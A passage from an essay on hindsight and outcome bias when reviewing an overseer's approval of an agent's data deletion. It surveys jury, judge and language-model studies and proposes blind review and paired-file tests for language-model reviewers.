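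The students decided without the discussion a real jury has, and they heard nothing about the burden of proof. People are also more inclined to assign blame at a trial than in a planning meeting. But the jurors also estimated a higher chance of a flood, so the setting is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The experiment can't show which group was closer to the true risk, because the planners may have underestimated the danger of a flood that hadn't happened yet. Even so, the jurors held the city to a standard that most people in its position would not have thought they had to meet.

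Planners who wanted the operator put the chance of a flood at 15.9% on average, and jurors who held the city liable put it at 17.8%. Some may have chosen a side first and then picked a number above the 10% threshold to match. A company that asks its reviewers for a probability should therefore not print the threshold next to the question.

### Juries, judges and anaesthetists

Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, found a gap of similar size among adults eligible for jury service. In their case, a railway had been ordered to stop using a hazardous stretch of track. Of the people who considered the order before any accident, 33% said the railway should stop. Of those who learned that it had carried on and a train had crashed, 67% condemned its conduct. According to The Jury Expert, a publication about juries, the average estimate of the chance of an accident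 was 34% in the first group and 59% in the second.

Raising the damage in the railway case from $240,000 to $24 million made no difference. Severity did matter in a study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), which Peters summarises. Anaesthetists judged the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. Some read that the patient's injury was temporary and others that it was permanent. Judgements that the care was appropriate fell by 31% when the injury was described as permanent. Peters notes that the research on severity is inconsistent, though most studies find an effect. If the effect extends to approvals, the overseer of 3 March would get a harsher review for the same approval if the company's backups failed than if they worked.

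Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave a criminal case to 84 German judges with one to eight years of trial experience, only some of whom knew what harm had followed. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, a summary of the research, those who knew found the harm more foreseeable and were therefore more likely to call the defendant negligent. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether any harm at all had been foreseeable.

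Research on American judges is more mixed. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) reports that federal magistrate judges who knew the result of an appeal overestimated how well they would have predicted it. But when about 900 judges considered whether the police had good grounds for a search, knowing what the search had found made no difference. In the railway case, 25% of judges who knew about the accident condemned the company, compared with 15% of those who didn't, which was not a significant difference. Legal training may therefore help with some questions, but a company can't assume that an experienced reviewer is immune to hindsight bias.

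Across the literature, the average effect of hindsight bias is modest. Wittlin cites two meta-analyses. One, covering 122 studies, found a small effect and estimated that at most 7% to 27% of people would decide differently because of the bias. The other, covering 95 studies, found a small to medium effect. The gaps in the drawbridge and railway experiments were larger, at about 33 percentage points. Both were close cases in which many people could have gone either way.

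Knowing the outcome changes fewer people's judgments when most would agree without knowing it. In a study by LaBine and LaBine (1996), 9% of people thought a therapist negligent when they did not know what the patient did next, and 24% did when they knew the patient had become violent. The 3 March approval is probably more like the drawbridge case. The screen was 15 minutes old and the rules did not require a refresh, so reasonable reviewers could disagree even without knowing about the customer data.

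### Checks that find nothing

Outcome bias can also count against careful people. Brazel and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers marked down auditors who had been suitably sceptical but whose extra work turned up no misstatement, even though the auditors had the same reasons for looking whether or not they found one.

Studies of searches and arrests also suggest that outcomes sway judgment. Wittlin reports one in which mock jurors considered an illegal police search of a man's home. If the jurors learned that the search had found nothing, or did not learn the result, 92% sided with the man, compared with 83% if they learned that it had found incriminating evidence. In another study, administrative law judges were more likely to say that a shop had improperly detained a Black teenager because of his race if he turned out not to have stolen anything.

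An overseer who escalates a deletion is in much the same position as the auditor. Suppose an escalation costs €100 in delays and a manager's time, and losing a volume of live data costs €200,000. If the manager is sure to spot live data, escalating is worthwhile whenever the chance that the volume holds any is above 1 in 2,000. An overseer could therefore escalate hundreds of times in a row, be right to do so each time, and never find a problem. A manager who sees only the results may conclude that this overseer wastes everyone's time.

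Overseers therefore face pressure both to escalate and to approve. Kamin and Rachlinski expected hindsight bias to make potential defendants spend too much on safety, since a court may fault them for any precaution they skipped. An overseer who worries mainly about accidents might likewise escalate too often. But complaints about false alarms can arrive every week, while a serious accident may never happen, so many overseers would probably learn to approve.

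A company can counter this by reviewing some escalations that uncovered no problem and asking whether the information available at the time justified them. It should be careful about rating overseers by the share of their escalations that uncover a real problem, because the easiest way to improve that figure is to escalate only the obvious cases.

### Which remedies work

Warnings about hindsight bias have a poor record. Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier experiments in which researchers told people about the bias, urged them to try harder or rewarded them for unbiased answers, and none of these worked. This may be partly because hindsight bias comes from careful thought. Oeberst and Goeckenjan explain that people look for causes of what happened and give little weight to facts that pointed to other outcomes. A reviewer who spends a week explaining the deletion could therefore end up more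 biased than one who spends an hour on it.

Considering other outcomes works better, especially if people have to write something down. Wittlin describes a study by Lowe and Reckers in which mock jurors judged an auditor who had considered a company stable six months before it failed. Jurors were more favourable to the auditor if they had first estimated the chances of two other endings, in which the company survived, and added one of their own. In the drawbridge experiment, the judge only asked jurors to think about alternatives. But in another experiment, people who had to come up with a long list of alternatives became more biased, perhaps because the effort made other endings seem far-fetched. Two would probably be enough for the deletion, and an easy one is that the label was right and nobody lost anything.

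Several experiments compared people given a remedy with people who did not know the outcome and with people who knew it but were given no remedy. In Stallard and Worthington's experiment, reported by Wittlin, a defence lawyer warned mock jurors that the other side wanted to turn them into "Monday-morning quarterbacks", an American term for people who criticise a team after the game. Matt Groebe, a doctoral student in psychology, tested a separate hearing on a version of the drawbridge case and described the results in The Jury Expert. His jurors decided whether the city was at fault before they learned how bad the damage was. The table shows the share of people who wanted the precaution or faulted its absence.

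| Remedy | Outcome unknown | Outcome known | Outcome known, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's warning (drawbridge) | 24% | 57.7% | 56.0% |
| Defence lawyer's warning | 29% | 57% | 37% |
| Separate hearing (drawbridge) | 41% | 95% | 54% |

The lawyer's warning worked much better than the judge's, although the drawbridge jurors had heard a similar appeal from the city's lawyer. Spoken warnings are therefore hard to rely on. Because the difference between 54% and 41% was not statistically significant, Groebe concluded that the separate hearing had eliminated the bias. That conclusion is too strong, since a 13-point difference may still be real.

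Groebe's jurors also knew that there had been a flood, and a second experiment suggests that people fill in what they aren't told. Jurors found the city liable 52% of the time after reading about a mild flood and imagining the most likely damage, and 76% of the time after reading about a disastrous flood and imagining the worst. If a company tells its reviewer about a loss but hides the amount, the reviewer may imagine a large one.

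Separate hearings have also affected verdicts in real courts. Wittlin cites a study of a federal court district in Illinois, where defendants won about a third of ordinary trials but over half of those that dealt with liability first. This doesn't prove that the split trials were more accurate. Peters points out that some biases favour defendants, such as jurors' distrust of people who sue, so removing only the bias against defendants could make verdicts worse overall.

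Reviewers may also be more careful if they know what is at stake for the person they are judging. In one study that Wittlin describes, mock jurors showed almost no bias after learning that an auditor found negligent could face a severe fine or expulsion from the profession. They may have become more accurate or just more lenient.

Kneer and Skoczen compared three remedies in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. Having people estimate the probability before they learned the outcome helped somewhat, as did having them consider alternatives. Having an expert state how likely the harm had been at the time worked best. For 3 March, the company can supply such a figure itself, using the error rate of past "scratch" labels as recorded by 14:30.

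### A blind review of the 3 March approval

In all these experiments, people who don't know the outcome set the standard for unbiased judgement. An outcome-blind review withholds the outcome from the reviewer too. The evidence for it is indirect, because none of the experiments tested it on approvals inside a company, but it is the most direct way to remove the cause of the bias.

Blind review needs at least two people. The preparer knows what happened and puts the files together, and the assessor judges them. For the 3 March approval, it could work like this:

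1. The preparer fills in a standard form with what was on record at 14:30. It covers the overseer's screen, the rules in force, the overseer's authority, the time available and the error rate for "scratch" labels.
2. The preparer fills in the same form for nine approvals that ended well, chosen by a fixed rule, such as the last nine deletions that overseers approved from a screen more than ten minutes old.
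3. The assessor, who has not heard about the lost data, reads the ten files in random order. For each one, the assessor writes down how likely it was that the volume held live data, two ways the deletion could have ended, and whether a reasonable overseer would have refreshed the screen first.
4. The company seals these answers with an outside timestamp before telling the assessor which deletion went wrong.

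The form has to be the same for every case because the preparer is biased too. Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which facts mattered once they believed they knew the outcome. A preparer who knows about the customer data could easily give the age of the screen a paragraph in the 3 March file and a single line in the others.

A negligence review is harder because the assessor needs to know what a refresh would have shown, but seeing the label "customer data" would reveal the outcome. The company can solve this by splitting the question. The assessor first decides whether a reasonable overseer would have refreshed the screen, given how burdensome a refresh would have been and how often labels were wrong. The assessor seals that answer before learning what a refresh would have shown, then decides whether skipping it caused the loss.

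The selection of cases can still reveal the outcome. If a company reviews only disputed approvals, the assessor can guess that each one ended badly. Wittlin makes a similar point about drivers who change lanes. Some of them are negligent, but the share is much higher among those who hit another car, so knowing how a case reached court is informative. Mixing in approvals that ended well makes the outcome harder to guess, but doesn't solve the problem. Even one bad ending in ten files is a far higher rate than overseers see in their normal work, and an assessor who knows how the scheme works will look for the file that ended badly.

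Other clues are easier to remove. Investigators usually interview people only after an accident, so a file containing an interview stands out, as does one containing chat messages collected only for the disputed case. The company can leave such material out of the blind stage or collect it for all ten approvals. It should also replace names and dates, and choose an assessor from another office if people have been talking about the deletion.

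If the assessor thinks all ten overseers should have refreshed their screens, the company has a bad practice, and disciplining only the overseer whose volume held live data would punish bad luck. If the assessor accepts the nine ordinary cases and criticises only the 3 March approval, the criticism is much more convincing, because the assessor did not know how any of the ten cases ended.

Some decisions are too well known for blind review. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest blind reports from expert witnesses in medical cases, but accept that they would be impossible in highly publicized ones. Any Canadian assessor, for example, would already have heard of Tumbler Ridge. The next best method may be to compare the decision directly with a similar one that had a different outcome. Kneer and Skoczen found that the outcome had much less influence when the same people judged both the lucky and the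 unlucky version of a case. A reviewer who already knows about the deletion could be given a matching approval that ended well and asked to explain any difference between the two verdicts.

### When the outcome is evidence

Blind review can hide useful information. Bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, so a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. Wittlin argues that courts too often dismiss this evidence as irrelevant. Wittlin imagines 200 decisions, half of them good and half bad. Three quarters of the good ones end well and three quarters of the bad ones end badly. Of the 100 bad endings, 75 then come from bad decisions, so someone who knows only that a decision ended badly should raise their estimate of the chance that it was a bad one from 50% to 75%.

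An outcome can be even more informative about an unknown risk. Take another company, which has never measured how often its "scratch" labels are wrong. A reviewer there thinks that the error rate is either 1% or 20%, and puts the odds at 80 to 20 in favour of the lower figure. An agent then deletes a volume labelled "scratch", and it turns out to have held live data. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that the error rate is 20% becomes:

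(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.040 / 0.048 ≈ 83%

The same result is easier to see with 1,000 such companies. If each made one deletion, the 800 with the low error rate would destroy live data 8 times, and the 200 with the high rate would do so 40 times. So 40 of the 48 accidents would happen where labels are often wrong. After an accident, a reviewer is therefore right to raise the probability that the company's labels are often wrong from 20% to 83%, and the overall estimate of the risk from 4.8% to 16.8%. A harmless deletion would have reduced the 20% only to about 17%.

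A reviewer has to consider what the overseer knew about the risk, as well as the risk itself. In *Finding Error*, Sanchirico (2003) argues that the outcome can also help show what a person knew, if they were in a position to know about the risk and are now unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. For example, if a product explodes, the explosion is evidence that it was dangerous. Since manufacturers tend to know how dangerous their products are, the explosion is also evidence that the manufacturer knew of the danger.

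Sanchirico demonstrates the reasoning with two urns, one holding 75 red balls and 25 black, the other 25 red and 75 black. A coin toss decides which urn is used. One group privately sees a ball drawn from it, and the ball goes back. A second group doesn't know the ball's colour and puts the chance that it was red at 50%. Both groups then see a red ball drawn from the same urn. The urn is now more likely to be the mostly red one, so the second group should raise the chance that the first group saw a red ball to 62.5%. The second group is therefore right to use a later event to revise its view of what the first group saw earlier.

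Part of the effect in the experiments may therefore be rational. Sanchirico points out that the drawbridge jurors could reasonably have assumed that the city, which had built and operated the bridge, knew more about the danger than the witnesses told them. Baron and Hershey's students may similarly have assumed that a surgeon knew things about the patient that the description left out. If people without the bias would give too little weight to outcomes as evidence, removing it could make their verdicts less accurate.

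The same issue has divided courts. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), which Wittlin discusses, a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. The officer said the movement had looked like an attempt to draw a weapon, but the driver was unarmed. Most of the appeal judges held that the jury should not have heard that the driver was unarmed, because the officer did not know it when he fired. The dissenters replied that this evidence could help the jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. Wittlin thinks such evidence is usually relevant.

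The dissenters' argument depends on the lack of an independent record of the movement. Sanchirico accepts that the outcome adds nothing once other evidence has fully established what the person knew. In the urn example, if the first group had written down the colour of its ball, the second group could read the note and ignore the later draw. The display record for 3 March serves the same purpose as that note. It contains the word "scratch", and the loss of the data can't make it any more likely that the screen said something else.

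Wittlin similarly distinguishes facts from judgement. Suppose a father bets half of his children's savings on black at roulette, with a 52.6% chance of losing. Whether the bet was prudent does not depend on where the ball lands, because everyone already knows the risk, so letting the result change that judgement would be outcome bias.

The outcome can therefore correct a reviewer's beliefs about the true risk or about something missing from the records, but it can't change what a fully known body of information justified. At the company with the unmeasured labels, an overseer who had good reason to put the odds at 80 to 20 faced an estimated risk of 4.8%, and the reviewer should judge the approval by that figure. The later estimate of 16.8% applies to the next deletion. If the overseer had private experience of the labels and won't talk about it, the reviewer may reasonably suspect that the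 overseer knew the risk was higher.

After the assessor has sealed the blind verdict on 3 March, the company can disclose the outcome to them. The assessor may then change the verdict, but has to name the factual belief that changed and explain why the outcome bears on it. "The overseer had probably heard about the move" would be an acceptable reason, though a weak one here. The outcome gives it some support, because a colleague could have mentioned the move only if it had happened, but an overseer who had heard about it would probably have refused the deletion. "They should have been more careful, considering what we lost" would not be acceptable, because it adds no information about what the overseer knew at 14:30.

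## Using a language model as the reviewer

A human assessor can judge the 3 March approval blind only once, because they can't forget that the customer data is gone after they've been told. A language model normally starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so the company can give a model the file as it stood at 14:30, store the verdict, then submit the same file with the outcome added, and repeat this as often as it likes. The model also hasn't heard about the deletion from colleagues.

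Researchers already use models to judge agents in a similar way. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking such judgements, a model rates each of an agent's steps based only on the information and tools the agent had at that step. To judge the overseer, the reviewing model would need the overseer's screen instead of the agent's input.

### Hindsight bias in models

Early tests were discouraging. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases using invented management decisions. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. All 20 models scored above zero for hindsight bias, with an average of 0.33. Under the usual version of the formula, a model scores 0.33 if it answers 60% to one version of a question and 40% to the other. The lowest score, 0.12, came from a very small model that failed to choose an answer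 in a third of its tests, so that score is weak evidence of good judgement.

These models are now at least two years old. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran a more careful test on recent ones and published the plan before collecting the main data. It used 90 short items, each with an everyday situation and two things that might follow from it. An item of this kind might describe a woman who leaves her umbrella at home and ask how likely she is to get wet. Each model estimated the probability of an outcome under three conditions, always in a new session:

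- before learning what happened
- after learning what happened, with an instruction to set it aside and predict from the situation alone
- after learning what happened, without that instruction

Hindsight bias would make the later estimates higher than the first. With the instruction, they were slightly lower in all four configurations that went through the full test: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting. Gemini's estimates fell by an average of 1.94 points at the low setting and 3.97 at the high one. Jhang had planned to test only for a rise, and so reports the fall as a description, not a confirmed result.

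Dropping the instruction raised the estimates by 3.93 points in Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.85 in Gemini at the high setting. Both changes are smaller than the 5 points Jhang chose in advance as the smallest effect of practical interest. Gemini's estimates without the instruction were still about 3 points below those made before disclosure (−3.97 + 0.85 = −3.12), so the instruction can't be the main reason they were low.

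The answer format mattered more for Gemini at the high setting. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the average shift went from −3.99 to +0.54. A company that tests a model with one answer format and uses another in its reviews may therefore get a different bias from the one it measured.

The experiment is good evidence that recent models don't automatically inflate the probability of whatever they are told happened. It is much weaker evidence about how they treat incident files. The items come from a public collection that dates from 2011, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. In that case their first estimates would already contain some hindsight, which the comparison would miss. The one-sentence situations also leave little room for the effect that Fischhoff found in people, where knowing the ending changed which facts seemed relevant. Finally,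 Jhang measured probabilities, not judgments of anyone's conduct, so the results don't show whether models are prone to outcome bias.

Longer material gives more cause for concern. Jhang reports that Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that knowing outcomes shifted models' judgements of clinical timelines in a way consistent with hindsight bias. A patient's timeline resembles an incident file more closely than the umbrella example does.

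In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher* (2026), a model ranked an agent's actions, first with only the history up to each action and then with more and more of what followed. Once the whole run was visible, an action's rank had moved by 3.30 places on average. Some of that movement was probably an improvement. In one run the agent had to heat a mug, and the model gave more credit to early steps after seeing that the heating depended on them. A change in ranking is therefore not enough to show bias, and the reviewer also has to know whether the later events contained information relevant to the decision.

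### When the outcome is in the file

It is safest to keep the outcome from the model instead of asking the model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared these approaches in disputes where one party was the user, since models tend to side with the user. They let two models consult a copy of themselves that did not know which party was the user, but the models rarely did this properly on their own. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer, the models followed it in 85% and 79% of cases and favoured the user much less than under simpler remedies. Some favouritism remained because the models sometimes overrode the blind answer. A company should therefore have its software withhold the outcome and store the blind verdict before the model sees anything else. The software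 should also withhold who is asking for the review and what they hope to hear.

Deleting the sentence that gives the outcome may not be enough. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks*, gave four fairly small models the cases of 1,053 emergency patients and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. The table shows how often the models were right.

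| What the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| A reconstruction of what was on record at arrival | 25.4% |
| A summary of the kind used in benchmarks, based on later notes | 39.7% |
| The history in the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Doctors write a discharge summary after they know the diagnosis. Removing the names of diagnoses lowered all three figures by a few points but left the gaps between them unchanged. Other words, such as "melena", a symptom of bleeding in the gut, still pointed to the diagnosis. Rewriting the arrival record in the style of the summaries raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so style explains little of the gap. Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because their arrival record lacked the account of the illness that a doctor would have taken at the bedside.

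An investigator who writes up the 3 March approval in June can leave similar traces. The write-up might call the label "unverified" or open with the age of the screen, and a search for the words "customer data" would miss both. Building the model's file from entries recorded by 14:30 is better. *From Sentiment to Signal*, which discusses hospital notes, recommends checking that every note was written before the moment of prediction, and removing or flagging text that reflects later decisions. A query on a bi-temporal record can check when notes were recorded, but finding text that reflects later decisions still needs a reader, because a note can keep its early time stamp after a later edit if the system that held it overwrites old text.

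The choice of documents can also reveal the outcome. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) took the fact that ranked as most important when the whole medical case was visible and inserted it after the first step of the case. Models then correctly diagnosed 48.5% of 33 cases, compared with 3.0% when the inserted fact was an ordinary one. If a company uses a model to pick the relevant documents for a review, that model must not be given the outcome either, or its selection will reveal much of the answer to the reviewer.

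### When the outcome is in the training data

A model's training data can also include the outcome of the decision it is reviewing. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about a loan to Kodak for making drug ingredients. Asked whether the news was good for Kodak's share price, a model answered "good" with complete confidence, and the shares rose by 318% the next day. The model may have inferred from the headline that the loan was good news, or it may have drawn on reports of the surge in its training data.

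No edit to the file can remove such a memory, so researchers have tried instructions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 477 forecasting questions. Some concerned events from before the models' training data ended and the rest concerned later events. The models had to answer as if it were before 1 January 2023. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score:

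score = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets of questions, as human forecasters did at the time (0.232 and 0.243).

Without the instruction, the models did far better on events they could have read about. The instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. It removed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars heavily. One model predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and supported this by listing ratifications that had not yet happened on the date it was supposed to be answering from.

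Most leaks were harder to see. When models trained to reason at length explained their answers, 98.8% of the explanations mentioned no later facts, yet these models kept a larger advantage than the others. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes checking each claim in a model's stated reasons for later knowledge and weighting it by its influence on the answer. This method would have caught the NATO answer, but it can't catch later knowledge that a model uses without stating it.

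For most internal reviews this kind of leak is a small problem. The deletion of 3 March never made the news, so a model could know about it only if somebody had trained it on the company's records. But a model trained after April 2026 may have learned about the PocketOS deletion and a dozen similar accidents, so it may rate a request to delete a volume as more alarming than a reasonable overseer would have in early March. The company can reduce this effect by including the error rate for "scratch" labels in the file, but it can't remove what the model has learned about those accidents.

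### Models that stop at a date

The other remedy is to use a model that never learned the outcome. Every model has a training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A model whose cutoff is before the Tumbler Ridge attack in February 2026 could judge OpenAI's June 2025 decision about the account.

Li and colleagues provide a useful test of this idea. They compared two models on questions about the last quarter of 2024 and instructed both to ignore later events. GPT-5.1 could not have known the answers because its training cutoff is September 2024, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ran to about the end of the year. DeepSeek scored much better, at 0.136 against 0.204 for GPT-5.1 (lower is better). On questions that came after both cutoffs, DeepSeek lost its lead and scored 0.23 against 0.21. The earlier cutoff therefore kept later knowledge out of the answers, which the instruction had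 failed to do.

An older model is usually less capable, and its provider may have withdrawn it. Its stated cutoff may also be wrong, or the developer may have added newer material in a later stage of training. One can check the cutoff by asking the model about events quarter by quarter, since its accuracy should fall at the cutoff. In Li and colleagues' data, the average score worsened by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek, each at its own cutoff.

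A developer could instead train a model from scratch only on text written before a chosen date, but dating the text is difficult. A web page published in 2024 and edited in 2026 may contain knowledge from 2026 under a 2024 date, the same fault as in a table that overwrites its old values. The quarterly check would also work for such a model, but Li and colleagues tried it only on ordinary ones. They leave open whether developers could remove specific knowledge from a finished model more reliably than an instruction can suppress it.

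### The paired-file test

A company can measure how much outcomes sway the model it plans to use, instead of relying on published results. It takes a set of past approvals and makes three versions of each file, identical except for the last line. There, it gives no outcome in the first version, states that the deletion did no harm in the second, and states that the deletion destroyed live data in the third. Kneer and Skoczen compared neutral and harmful outcomes in much the same way in experiments with people.

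The model rates how reasonable each approval was at decision time, from 0 to 100. Each version needs a new session. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, a study of medical decisions, models reconsidered a case after reading one extra sentence, and their behaviour depended on the set-up, including whether they could still see their earlier answer. Answers also vary from run to run, so the company should repeat each version several times and average the ratings.

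Here are invented results for four files:

| File | No outcome | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March approval | 62 | 66 | 48 | 18 |
| Approval B | 80 | 82 | 74 | 8 |
| Approval C | 45 | 47 | 37 | 10 |
| Approval D | 71 | 73 | 69 | 4 |
| Average | 64.5 | 67 | 57 | 10 |

The outcome moves the average rating by 10 points. Most of this is a penalty for bad luck, since a bad outcome lowers the rating by 7.5 points and a good one raises it by only 2.5. If the company treats ratings below 50 as grounds for discipline, the outcome alone decides the case of 3 March.

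Four files are too few for a reliable average. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 19.4 points. With 50 files that varied as much as these do, it would extend about 1.7 points either side of the average. Running the same four files more often would not help nearly as much, because the differences between files would remain.

Some shift can be legitimate, because a bad outcome is evidence about a risk that nobody has measured. The test should therefore use files that contain everything the overseer had, including the error rate for "scratch" labels.

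A model that calls every approval reasonable would pass this test perfectly, so the company also has to check that the model notices bad decisions. *trajectory-judge* (2026) shows that the share of faults a judge catches can be misleading on its own. Its researchers inserted single faults into correct runs of a customer support agent. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply seemed to catch between 34% and 76% of four types of fault, but none of these had changed the reply, and the judge was mostly flagging runs at random. The paper therefore subtracts the share of clean runs that a judge flags from the share of faulty runs it flags. When told to check every step, the same model flagged all the faults of those types and none of 100 clean runs.

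For approvals, the company could alter copies of 50 files so that the screen shows "customer data" and the overseer approves anyway. If the model criticises 45 of the altered files and 10 of the originals, its score is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Both results apply only to the model version and wording tested, so the company should repeat the tests whenever either changes.

The paired-file test can fail for a famous case. A model trained on accounts of Tumbler Ridge has already learned the outcome, whichever version of the file it gets. Its three ratings may then be almost identical and so look unbiased, even if the outcome had lowered all three.
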